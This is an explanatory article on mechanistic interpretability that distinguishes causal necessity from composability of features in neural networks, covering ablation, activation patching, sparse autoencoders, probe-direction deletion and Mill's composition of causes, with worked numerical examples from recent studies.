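# Causal necessity and functional composability of features in neural networks

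## Two questions about a feature inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Much of this work studies features, which are directions or units in the network's internal activity that researchers take to represent one property each, such as the language of a text or the grammatical number of a noun. To test a proposed feature, researchers intervene on it by removing it from a run of the network or adding it to a run that lacked it, then record what happens to the output.

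These interventions can seem to contradict each other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give a hypothetical example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, in which a language model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early part of the model copies the "Nobel" feature to the position of "Peace", and a later unit raises the score of "Prize" when both are present there. If a researcher deletes the copied feature, the model no longer produces "Prize". But adding the same feature while the model runs on unrelated words does not produce "Prize" either, because "Peace" is missing.

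The deletion tests whether the working model depends on the feature, and it does. The addition tests whether the feature has an effect without the features that usually accompany it, and it has none. Adding "Peace" alone would also do nothing, but adding both would bring "Prize" back. Someone who measured the two features separately and summed the results would therefore predict no effect for the pair, even though together they produce the whole effect. The deletion tests necessity, which means that the behaviour disappears when the feature does. Composability is a property of several features together, and it holds when their separate effects add up to their joint effect.

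### The residual stream and its features

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token. Its layers update that vector in turn, and the running vector is the residual stream. The structural parts of a layer are its components. Attention heads mostly move information from one token's position to another, while a feed-forward block, also known as a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither overwrites the stream. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that after two layers the stream is

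h₂ = h₀ + A₁ + F₁ + A₂ + F₂

where h₀ encodes the token itself and A and F are the outputs of the attention heads and the feed-forward block in each layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out the same sum for any number of layers and explain its appeal: it lets researchers split the model's computation into one contribution per component.

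The later terms in this sum depend on the earlier ones. The network computes A₂ from h₀ + A₁ + F₁ using a nonlinear function, whose output for a sum of two vectors is generally not the sum of its outputs for each vector. Removing F₁ from the stream therefore also changes A₂ and F₂. A rescaling step called layer normalisation, which Barez and colleagues omit from their equation for simplicity, also makes the weight of each contribution depend on the size of the whole stream.

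A network's components are easy to identify but make poor units of meaning. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads have the same problem. One common explanation is that a network stores more properties than its vectors have dimensions by giving each property its own direction across many neurons. This is why researchers are interested in features. Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in their definition of a feature. When testing whether a feature has a causal role, it is safer to drop that requirement and define a feature as any direction or unit that researchers take to represent one property.

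The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small additional network that researchers train to rewrite the activity of the large one as a sum of a few entries from a big dictionary. An early paper on the method, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), took the idea from an older field, sparse dictionary learning. In the form that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use, an activity vector x becomes

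x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + e

The v's are fixed directions, the features. The f's give the strength of each feature on the current input, and nearly all of them are zero. The constant b is the same for every input, and e is the part of x that the SAE fails to reproduce. Training penalises both the size of e and the total size of the f's, which keeps the sum short. Marks and colleagues use dictionaries with 64 times as many features as x has entries, and e still accounts for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in x.

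An SAE writes activity as a sum by construction, but that does not settle whether the effects of its features add up. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, point out that layers downstream of the SAE can make features reinforce, suppress or depend on one another.

Researchers who find the parts of a network that matter for one behaviour often group them into a circuit, a subset of the network's components that they claim carries out the behaviour. The parts may be attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Marks and colleagues use SAE features and the leftover terms.

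### Measuring the behaviour

Measuring an effect requires a number, called the response, that rises and falls with the behaviour. A transformer ends by assigning every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It converts these scores to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A standard test sentence is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". The usual response here is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Mary" to that of "John". A difference of 0 means the names are equally likely, and a difference of 2 means "Mary" is about seven times as likely as "John".

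Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure more than the alternatives. Anything that raises the logits of all names equally cancels out, so the measure isolates the choice between Mary and John from the prediction that a name comes next. Unlike probability, it is also close to a linear function of the residual stream. They note that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

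Whether the effects of two components add up can depend on the metric used to measure them. If only two answers are possible and each component adds 2 to the logit difference regardless of the other, their effects add exactly on the logit scale. The effects of the same components on the probability of the right answer don't add, and the combined effect can be larger or smaller than the sum depending on the starting logit difference. From a starting difference of −4, each component alone raises the probability by about 10 percentage points and both together raise it by 48, far more than the sum. From a starting difference of 0, each alone raises it by 38 points and both together again raise it by 48, far less than the sum.

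The logit difference also has a weakness. It can rise because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell. A run on misleading input usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so an intervention that only damages the model can look like partial recovery, because it pushes all answers towards equality. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual answers as well.

### Taking out and putting in

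Ablation removes a feature or component from a run. Later layers still need a vector in that place, so every ablation is a replacement, and types of ablation differ in what they substitute.

Zero ablation replaces an activation with zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses this method but concedes that zero is an arbitrary value to the model. Mean ablation substitutes the average activation over a reference set of inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. If a head writes nearly the same vector on every prompt, zero ablation removes that vector, which later layers may rely on, whereas mean ablation keeps it and removes only the variation between prompts.

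Resample ablation replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another input. The term covers two ways of choosing that input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* uses it only when the input is drawn independently and lists counterfactual ablation as a separate method, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses it when the input is deliberately paired with the original.

In activation patching, researchers run a model on paired inputs and copy an internal value from one run into the other. Suppose the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome", and the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in". In noising, the researcher runs the clean prompt, overwrites one component's output with the value saved from the Louvre run, and checks whether the model stops answering "Rome". In denoising, the researcher runs the Louvre prompt, overwrites the component's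 output with the value saved from the Colosseum run, and checks whether "Rome" returns. Both prompts are English statements about a landmark, so the swap doesn't affect whatever in the model handles English or landmarks in general. A patching result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. To find where the model represents the language of the text, Heimersheim and Nanda would instead patch from an Italian version of the sentence.

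They describe noising as a test of what is necessary to maintain a behaviour and denoising as a test of what is sufficient to restore it, and they warn that neither result implies the other. In the "Nobel Peace" case, noising finds every part of the mechanism. Denoising finds only the later unit, whose clean value already contains the work of everything before it. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, treat the two directions as measurements of distinct causal quantities and give the gap between them a name, interaction:

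interaction = (drop in the response under noising) − (rise in the response under denoising)

For the copied "Nobel" feature the drop is the whole effect and the rise is zero, so all of it is interaction.

Steering also inserts something into the network, but its aim is to change what the model writes. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activity h with h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α a chosen strength. Denoising inserts a value that the network produced on a real input, whereas a steering vector can be any size, including sizes that no input would produce. An engineer who wants two changes at once may add two steering vectors. Whether the model then shows both changes, each as strongly as it did alone, is a question about composability.

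### The two properties in one notation

Ma and colleagues use a notation that fits all of these experiments. The experimenter chooses a set of features and a way of removing them. For any subset S of the chosen features, g(S) is the response when the features in S are present and the other chosen features are removed, with everything else in the run held fixed. g(full) is the response of the intact run, and g(empty) is the response with all the chosen features removed.

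Ma and colleagues choose the 16 most active SAE features on each prompt and remove a feature by subtracting its term, strength times direction, from the activity vector. In the empty case, all 16 are removed, but the prompt, the other features and the SAE's leftover term stay in place. Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, so in practice one measures a sample. Marks and colleagues write m(C) for a similar quantity, but they set every node outside the circuit C to its average value, so their empty case is a model that has information about the task but none about the particular input. A value of g therefore means little unless one knows which features could be removed and what replaced them.

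In this notation, a feature i is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour is present at g(full) and absent at g(full without i). A set of features is composable if g(full) − g(empty) equals or nearly equals the sum of the separate effects g({i}) − g(empty) over all features i in the set. The exact definitions must specify how large a drop counts as absence and how close counts as nearly equal.

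Apart from the intact run, the two properties also depend on different runs. With three features a, b and c, the necessity of a depends on the intact run, g({a, b, c}), and on g({b, c}). The composability of the three depends on g({a, b, c}), g(empty) and the single-feature runs g({a}), g({b}) and g({c}).

### Words in use

"Causal necessity" and "functional composability" are not an established pair of terms. "Causal" means that the evidence comes from intervening on the network, not from correlations. "Functional" means that composability is about whether effects on the network's behaviour add up, not whether the vectors inside it do.

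The literature mostly calls the first property "necessity" and pairs it with "sufficiency". Barez and colleagues call a component necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. This definition of sufficiency is stricter than what a denoising run tests, because the rest of the network stays active on the corrupted input around the patched component. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses "sufficient" more weakly, for an intervention that shifts the model's output on average, and treats necessity as a claim about what would have happened on a specific input. Anyone claiming sufficiency needs to specify what the rest of the network was doing.

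The vocabulary for composability is less settled. Ma and colleagues use the terms "behavioral compositionality" and additivity, and they call whatever the sum of separate effects leaves out interaction. In their usage, features compose best when a sum is enough. The word "compositional" can mislead on its own, because *PolySAE* (2026), which extends the SAE with terms for combinations of features, uses it for structure that a sum cannot express, such as "star" and "coffee" together yielding "Starbucks".

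## What it means for a feature to be necessary

The earlier definition of necessity left open how far the response has to fall before a behaviour counts as lost. An exact version needs a threshold τ, so that the behaviour is present when the response is above τ and lost when it is at τ or below. Feature i is then necessary for the behaviour on a given input if

g(full) > τ ≥ g(full without i)

When the response is the logit difference, τ = 0 is a natural choice, because a negative difference means the wrong answer has the higher logit. For a set of inputs, a researcher can report the share on which the condition holds.

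### Four choices behind the definition

Whether a feature meets this condition depends on the ablation, the inputs, the threshold and whatever else is present in the network.

Suppose a feature has strength 3 on every prompt in a test set, and the model answers correctly as long as the strength is above 1. Zero ablation sets the strength to 0, so the model no longer answers correctly, while mean ablation replaces 3 with 3 and changes nothing. The feature is therefore necessary only under zero ablation, and both results are valid. Some experiments on SAE features replace the network's activity with the SAE's reconstruction minus one feature, which also removes whatever the SAE failed to reproduce. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) therefore use the full reconstruction as their baseline in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, so that the baseline and ablated runs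 differ only in the feature.

The inputs matter because removing the same feature can have different effects in different contexts. Hoang and colleagues removed single SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, in many contexts and recorded how the logits changed. The changes caused by one feature rarely lay along a single direction. They were most scattered for features active in copying and rule-following tasks, where the right output depends on the prompt. A copying feature may therefore be necessary for different words on different prompts.

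The threshold τ determines whether a partial drop counts as a loss. If removing a feature lowers the logit difference from 3.7 to 3.0, the behaviour counts as preserved at τ = 0 but not at τ = 3.5. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that circuit researchers often measure continuous effects and then keep or discard each component at an arbitrary cut-off. This makes the circuit look more definite than the measurements behind it.

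Whether a feature is necessary also depends on the rest of the network. If two features can each sustain a behaviour alone, removing one leaves the behaviour intact, so neither is necessary. Once one is gone, removing the other destroys the behaviour, so the remaining feature has become necessary even though the prompt, ablation and threshold are the same.

### Contributing features and necessary sets

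Many features affect a behaviour without being necessary for it. A feature contributes if removing it lowers the response but leaves it above τ. Suppose a logit difference of 6 is the sum of three features' contributions of 2 each, and τ is 1. Removing one feature leaves 4 and removing two leaves 2, so the behaviour persists in both cases. None of the features is individually necessary, but the three are collectively necessary because removing them all leaves 0 and the behaviour disappears.

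Collective necessity is easy to show for a large enough set, since removing every feature in a layer would destroy almost any behaviour. A claim about a set is more informative if the set is minimal, meaning that keeping any one member preserves the behaviour, or if removing the set does far more damage than removing a random set of the same size.

### Redundant causes

The removal test applies a philosophical idea about causation. David Hume wrote in 1748 that a cause is something without which the effect would not have existed, and David Lewis formalized this idea in 1973. In Lewis's account, an effect depends on a cause if it would occur with the cause but not without it. Mueller argues that interpretability researchers have adopted this theory together with its known problems.

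Overdetermination occurs when an effect has several causes that would each have been enough. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so by the removal test neither rock broke it. The same thing can happen when two neurons feed a third and either input alone brings the third to its maximum output. Removing one input then changes almost nothing, so a search that removes one neuron at a time will discard both. Mueller's example is a pair of neurons that respond to geographical and political terms and both help the model predict country names. On a narrow set of prompts, they could be interchangeable.

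Searching for causes one at a time is fast but can miss some of them. Mueller objects to this trade-off because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the search would then systematically miss those kinds. It is uncertain how often this happens, and Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push the output in the same direction, their effects usually accumulate, so removing any one of them causes a measurable drop. Most features that look redundant would then be contributors whose effects fall below a researcher's cut-off.

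Pre-emption is a related problem for which there is better evidence. For example, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would have broken a moment later. Some attention heads are similar backups that take over when another head fails. Mueller writes that simple ablation would discover the active component but not its backup. But if the backup fully compensates for the loss, removing the active component leaves the response unchanged, and the researcher misses both. Someone who already suspects a component can remove it and check which others have become necessary.

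When causes act simultaneously, there is no obvious component to test first, and n components have 2ⁿ subsets. Mueller suggests a greedy search that builds a set one component at a time. Another suggestion is to count a component as a cause if removing it weakens the behaviour or if inserting it where it was inactive produces the behaviour. This rule would identify both of the interchangeable neurons, but passing only the insertion test does not show that a component is necessary.

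Necessity also does not always carry over from one step of a computation to the next. In an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder was necessary for the hiker to duck, and ducking was necessary for the hiker to survive, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder. Mueller found a related gap in the circuit that Marks and colleagues identified for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The circuit contained a feature for "the next number" but nothing that explained where this feature came from. Mueller then measured effects on that feature's activation instead of on the model's answer, and found earlier features that detect single numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. A feature can matter for an intermediate result but have too little effect on the answer to be included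 in the circuit.

### Parts of a sufficient combination

Many of these cases fit what the philosopher J. L. Mackie called an INUS condition in 1965, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. His example was a short circuit that starts a house fire. The short circuit was insufficient alone, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. Together, these three conditions were sufficient for a fire, and the short circuit was a necessary part of the combination. But the combination was unnecessary, because houses also catch fire in other ways.

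Suppose a model gives an answer when features a and b are both present, or when c and d are both present. On a prompt that activates only a and b, the model no longer gives the answer if either is removed, so both are necessary. On a prompt that activates all four, removing any one feature doesn't change the answer, but removing a and c together does, because it breaks both pairs. No feature is sufficient alone on any prompt.

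Most features in language models probably have this status, at least once a threshold is set for counting the behaviour as present or absent. They need other features to have an effect, as the copied "Nobel" feature needs "Peace", and the model often has another way to reach the same answer. That would explain why a feature can be necessary in one experiment and dispensable in another without either experiment being wrong.

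### Why sufficiency does not show necessity

Inserting a value into part of a network and seeing a behaviour appear does not show that the part is necessary for the behaviour, because other pathways may be equally sufficient. Researchers are often tempted to call the part "the mechanism" for the behaviour after such a result, an inference that *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses as a case study. The insertion does not show either of the things this label implies, which are that the output would have been different without the part and that no other part would have done the same job.

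Overstatement of this sort may be common. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. This was a pilot study, and its result depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" as causal claims, which the papers' writers may not have intended.

Joshi and colleagues regard necessity as harder to establish than an average effect, because a claim about one input requires a model of what stays fixed. Mueller is more optimistic and notes that researchers have full access to a network's computations. The two positions are compatible. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with a feature removed and see exactly what happens, which is impossible with a patient in a clinical trial. But the researcher must still decide what should replace the feature and which other parts of the network can react.

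Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching and ablation measure different quantities even in a very simple model. The model computes a score by adding up contributions from n features:

s(x) = s₀(x) + β₁α₁(x) + … + βₙαₙ(x)

Here αᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on input x, βᵢ is the effect of one unit of that feature on the score, and s₀ is everything else. The model answers A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. Take an input x_A that gets answer A and an input x_B that gets answer B. The two interventions change the score on x_B as follows:

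- Patching feature i from x_A into the run on x_B adds βᵢ(αᵢ(x_A) − αᵢ(x_B)).
- Deleting feature i from the run on x_B subtracts βᵢαᵢ(x_B).

The effect of the patch depends on how much the feature differs between the two inputs, while the effect of the deletion depends only on the feature's strength on x_B, so either effect can be large when the other is small.

Khemais's example works for two or more features, and three are the most informative case. Let every β be 1, let each feature have strength 1 on x_A and −½ on x_B, and let s₀ be ½. The score on x_B is then ½ − 1½ = −1, so the model answers B. Patching in any one feature from x_A raises the score by 1½ to +½, which switches the answer to A. Deleting any one feature raises the score by only ½ to −½, so the answer stays B. Each feature is therefore sufficient to produce answer A, but none is individually necessary for answer B. Deleting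 all three raises the score to +½ and switches the answer to A, so together they are necessary for answer B.

In the same results, whether a feature is necessary depends on the choice of ablation. Patching a value from x_A into the run on x_B also removes the original value, so it is a resample ablation with x_A as the other input. Each of the three features is individually necessary for answer B under that ablation, but none of them is under deletion.

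Khemais found a similar pattern in a small transformer trained on an artificial task. Patching one site with its activation from another input pushed the output beyond what that other input produces, but ablating the site left most answers correct. The proof assumes that removing one feature doesn't change the others. In a real transformer it does, so the exact formulas no longer hold.

### Deleting a direction and deleting the information

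Researchers often look for a variable inside a network by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the variable from the network's activations. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, define a direction w. To test whether the network uses the variable, researchers often delete that direction by replacing the activation vector h with h − (h·w)w, then measure how much worse the network does.

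In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested this method on small four-layer networks trained on artificial tasks. In Parity, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports after each digit whether the number of ones so far is odd. In S3, it tracks the order of three objects through a series of rearrangements. In Dyck-2, it reports how many brackets are currently open. Jiang trained each of five architectures four times from different random starting points. The architectures included a transformer and two versions of Mamba, which uses an updated state instead of attention to carry information forward.

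Deleting the probe's direction reduced accuracy on Parity and S3 by only 0 to 4.9 per cent. The networks may still use the variables the probes had found, because when Jiang trained a new probe on the activity after the deletion, it decoded the variable about as well as before. For Mamba on Parity, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after it.

Suppose a network stores a variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first number. Deleting that direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second number. If the network also reads the second number, it performs as well as before. If it reads the first, it fails even though the second number still holds y. Jiang found this kind of failure on Dyck-2, where deleting one direction reduced accuracy by close to a third while a new probe still read the bracket depth perfectly. Deleting one direction is therefore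 a fair test of whether the network depends on that direction, but not of whether it depends on the variable.

Jiang used an existing method, iterative nullspace projection, to remove the variable itself. The method trains a probe, deletes its direction, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats until no probe does better than chance or until 100 of the layer's 128 directions are gone. Jiang then deleted all these directions from the running network and compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. Damage was measured as the relative drop, which is the accuracy lost divided by the network's original accuracy above chance. On Parity and S3, the relative drop was between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. For random deletions, it was between 0 and 0.039. The directions that carried the variable were collectively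 necessary, although deleting only the one that the first probe found had done little damage.

The exception was Mamba on Parity, where the average drop was 0.46. Results varied so much between the four trained networks that Jiang does not treat the exception as a property of Mamba. In one network, no probe could read parity after 23 deletions, yet the network lost no accuracy. Later layers can't have provided a second route, because the deletion came after the last of the four layers. More likely, parity survived in a form that linear probes miss, which Jiang acknowledges is a possibility for the method in general.

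Two details weaken the contrast somewhat. In seven of the ten combinations, at least some networks reached the limit of 100 directions before the probes fell to chance, so part of the variable was still readable. An appendix also reports drops of 19 and 32 per cent for deleting a single direction on Parity, which is hard to reconcile with the 0 to 4.9 per cent in the main text. Even so, erasing the larger set caused a much larger drop than any of these in most of the networks.

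Whether something is necessary can also depend on the kind of part a researcher removes, because several attention heads can be interchangeable and still write to the same necessary directions. In the transformer trained on Dyck-2, all four heads in the first layer attend to the text in nearly the same way, and Jiang infers that no single head is necessary. But deleting 32 of the directions that carry the bracket count at that layer produced a relative drop of 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions.

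### Features for single words

A further difficulty with pretrained language models is that researchers seldom know exactly what a feature represents. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, mostly avoided this problem by choosing SAE features that each stand for one token and its variants. They removed each feature wherever it was active by subtracting its term from the residual stream, then measured the change in that token's logit. For comparison, they removed other features of similar average strength from the same SAE.

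The token's logit fell significantly more than in the comparison group in 178 of 208 layers, across seven pairings of a model with a set of SAEs. Cho and colleagues had picked features whose directions resemble the token's embedding, the vector that represents it on entry to the model, so some effect on that token was to be expected. They therefore also compared these features with others that resemble the embedding about as closely, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine tests.

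The damage to the logit grew with depth. The averages below are for two Gemma models, each with two families of SAE trained in different ways.

| Model and SAE family | Change in logit, first quarter of layers | Change in logit, last quarter of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 |
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | −0.020 | −0.262 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 |
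| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | −0.010 | −0.043 |

Removing features from early layers had little direct effect on the output but disturbed the layers that followed 4 to 16 times as much as removing features from late layers did. A researcher who measured only the final logit would miss most of what the early features do.

Cho and colleagues call a feature necessary if removing it reliably lowers the logit, whereas the definition used here requires the behaviour to disappear. Removing a feature changed the logit by more than 0.1 for only 13 per cent of the features for ordinary nouns, and for 58 per cent of those for numbers and digits. These effects are small, so most of the features they tested are better described as contributing to the behaviour than as necessary for it.

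Cho and colleagues' recovery measure tests whether the rest of the layer still supports the token after a feature is removed. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which tokens already rank highly there. A feature counts as recovered if the token's rank after removal is no worse than about twice what it was before. Recovery was 96 to 98 per cent for LlamaScope, a family of SAEs for Llama-type models, and 62 to 71 per cent for GemmaScope on the two Gemma-2 models. They interpret high recovery as redundancy, with other features making up for the missing one. It could also mean that the feature had little influence on the token's rank to begin with.

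They attribute much of the difference to how the SAEs were trained. The full-depth LlamaScope tests used different language models from the GemmaScope tests, which may explain part of the difference. A cleaner comparison matched 627 tokens between BatchTopK and GemmaScope features on the same Gemma models. Removing BatchTopK features did more damage, though the difference in the token's rank was small. How necessary a feature is therefore depends partly on the dictionary a researcher uses to divide up the network's activity.

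### Fifteen name features

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) removed several features at once from GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The model's task was to complete sentences like the one about John and Mary. Munigety trained an SAE on the model's activity at the last token after layer 9 and found features that were strongly active when a particular name was the right answer and weakly active when that name was the repeated one.

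Removing one such feature lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67, from about 3.8, on prompts where its name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Munigety then removed the fifteen most selective features together. The average logit difference fell from 3.71 to 3.33, and accuracy fell from 100 to 98.4 per cent. Munigety concluded that the features contribute to the behaviour but are not necessary for it, even collectively.

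The conclusion about single features is well supported, but the one about the whole group is less secure. Each feature responds mainly to its own name, so on any prompt most of the fifteen were probably almost inactive, and removing them changed the activity very little. This would explain why accuracy fell to 98.4 per cent with the first removal and stayed there for all the others. The fifteen features also account for only 31 per cent of the variance in the activity, so the name may well have remained readable from the rest. Training a new probe after the removal, as Jiang did, would show whether the name was still readable.

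Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. Among the ten features Munigety examined most closely, those that distinguished more sharply between a name as the answer and the same name as the repeated one tended to have smaller effects when removed (a correlation of −0.56). When Munigety rephrased the sentences, the features stayed active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42, and the effect for the name "Sid" fell from 0.85 to 0.08. With a threshold between those last two values, the "Sid" feature would look important only in the original phrasing.

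### States the network never enters

One objection to all these experiments is that ablation puts a network into a state it never reaches on real text. If the behaviour then disappears, the cause may be general disruption to the network rather than the loss of the feature. Mueller repeats an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in which the joint activity of two neurons always lies on a circle. Mean ablation moves it to the centre, which no input produces.

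Choosing a better replacement value reduces the problem. Mueller considers zero ablation reasonable for SAE features because they are zero by default. Resample ablation uses values the network actually produces, but it may put them in a context where they would never occur.

The strongest reply is to damage the network equally in some other way and compare the results, as Jiang did with random deletions. On Parity, removing the same number of random directions was just as artificial, but it barely hurt performance. Jiang also compared single probe directions with random directions along which the activity varied by a similar amount, and removing the random ones never produced a relative drop above 0.004. General fragility can't explain these differences.

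The same control also supports the objection in some cases. On Dyck-2, deleting 100 random directions produced relative drops of 0.31 to 0.64, so much of the damage from deleting the chosen directions may have had nothing to do with bracket depth. Jiang therefore relied on deletions of 32 directions, because deleting that many random directions did little harm in the transformer and the Mamba networks. Even a good control can't rule out that later layers fail because deletion puts an unfamiliar value in the directions they read, and that they could work with a different value.

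The objection is much weaker when the behaviour survives the ablation. If a model still answers correctly in an unnatural state, the feature the researcher ablated was not necessary for the answer, provided the ablation really removed it.

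## What it means for effects to add up

Unlike necessity, composability requires at least two features, because a single feature has no joint effect to compare with its separate effect. A feature can compose with one feature but not with another. For example, the copied "Nobel" feature doesn't compose with "Peace", but it would compose with a feature that changed the score of "Prize" by the same amount whether or not "Nobel" was present.

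The earlier definition compares g(full) − g(empty) with the sum of the single-feature effects. Because it ignores every other subset, the two can match by accident. Suppose a and b together raise the response by 1 more than their separate effects predict, while b and c together raise it by 1 less. The two discrepancies cancel when all three features are present, and the set passes. A stricter definition requires the sum to be right for every subset S:

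g(S) = g(empty) + sum over i in S of wᵢ, where wᵢ = g({i}) − g(empty)

The joint effect of several features rarely equals the sum of their individual effects exactly, so a researcher has to choose a tolerance. Dividing the discrepancy by the joint effect works badly when features oppose each other. If two features have effects of +3 and −3 and a joint effect of 0.1, the discrepancy is only 0.1, but that is 100% of the joint effect. Dividing by the spread of the response across subsets of the features avoids this problem.

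A researcher can also measure separate effects from the other end, by removing one feature at a time from the intact run. For two features, the interaction is

I = g({a, b}) − g({a}) − g({b}) + g(empty)

The effects of inserting each feature alone sum to the joint effect minus I, and the effects of removing each feature alone sum to the joint effect plus I. If two features reinforce each other, adding up the single insertions therefore underestimates the joint effect, and adding up the single removals overestimates it by the same amount.

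### Three claims about adding up

The claim that features "add up" can mean three things. It can mean that the activation vector is the sum of the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. It can mean that the features' effects on the response add up, which is composability. Or it can mean that adding the features to a run that lacks the behaviour produces it, which makes the set sufficient against that background.

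Much of the theory of features concerns only the activation. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes from Anthropic, Chris Olah defines a linear representation by two conditions: features combine by addition, and a more intense feature is a longer vector in the same direction. Neither condition concerns the network's output. Addition may be incomplete even as an account of what a network represents. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that researchers also need to explain how networks represent relationships between features. If a network only added the vectors for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", a red square with a blue circle would have the same representation as a blue square with a red circle.

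An SAE's linear decoder guarantees addition in the activation and nothing more, because the response need not be a linear function of the activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) contains an example simple enough to work by hand. Let v and u be perpendicular directions of length 1, and let an SAE write the activation v as the sum of two contributions:

v = (½v + 2u) + (½v − 2u)

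The sideways parts cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect. Removing either contribution gives a squared error of ¼ + 4 = 4.25, but removing both gives an error of only 1. The separate effects sum to 8.5, more than eight times the joint effect, even though the decoder is linear. If the sideways parts had length ½ instead of 2, the decoder would still be linear, but removing either one of the contributions would give an error of ½, and the separate effects would sum exactly to the joint effect.

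The same paper also reports effects on a language model's behaviour, with cross-entropy loss as the response. This loss is higher when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the researchers took the 50 SAE features whose individual removal did the most damage. They split each feature's contribution into a part along the direction in which the activity varies most and a part perpendicular to it. They then removed either the whole contributions or only one of the parts.

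| What they removed | Sum of 50 separate increases in loss | Increase when they removed all 50 together |
|---|---|---|
| Whole contributions | 5.50 | 5.65 |
| Parts along the main direction | 0.28 | 4.43 |
| Perpendicular parts | 5.07 | 1.98 |

The other two rows suggest that the whole contributions look almost perfectly composable only by coincidence. When contributions are removed one at a time, nearly all the damage comes from losing their perpendicular parts. Removing the parts along the main direction together does far more damage than their separate effects predict, while removing the perpendicular parts together does less, and these discrepancies nearly cancel in the totals. The comparison is imperfect because the joint removal overflowed the usual number format and the researchers repeated it in another, but a rounding difference is unlikely to explain a gap between 0.28 and 4.43.

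Composable features need not be sufficient. If a run starts with a logit difference of −5 and two features add 1 and 2 to it, their effects sum exactly, but the result is −2 and the model still gives the wrong answer. Features can also be jointly sufficient but not composable, as when adding "Nobel" and "Peace" together produces "Prize" although neither does anything alone. Features that compose in one run may not compose in another. Hoang and colleagues cite earlier findings that steering effects vary between inputs and sometimes go against the intended direction.

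The separate effects in the sum have to be measured by intervention. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the measured effect of an edit with the change predicted by a linear regression of the output on a feature's activation. It warns that a strong association need not mean a large effect. If two features are always active together and only one influences the output, a separate regression for each would predict an effect for both. Adding the two predictions would count the same influence twice.

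### Mill's composition of causes

The question of when effects add up is older than neural networks. John Stuart Mill discussed it in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (Book III, chapter VI). He called the principle that the joint effect of two causes is the sum of their separate effects, with all other conditions the same, the "Composition of Causes". Mechanical forces follow this principle. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other.

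Opposing causes can still compose. When a stream fills a reservoir as fast as a drain empties it, the water level stays the same, but Mill argued that each cause has its full effect and that the total is a sum with one negative term. He noted in a footnote that the drain slows as the water level and pressure fall, but thought this did not affect the principle. In the terms used here, it is an interaction, because the amount the drain removes depends on what the stream has added.

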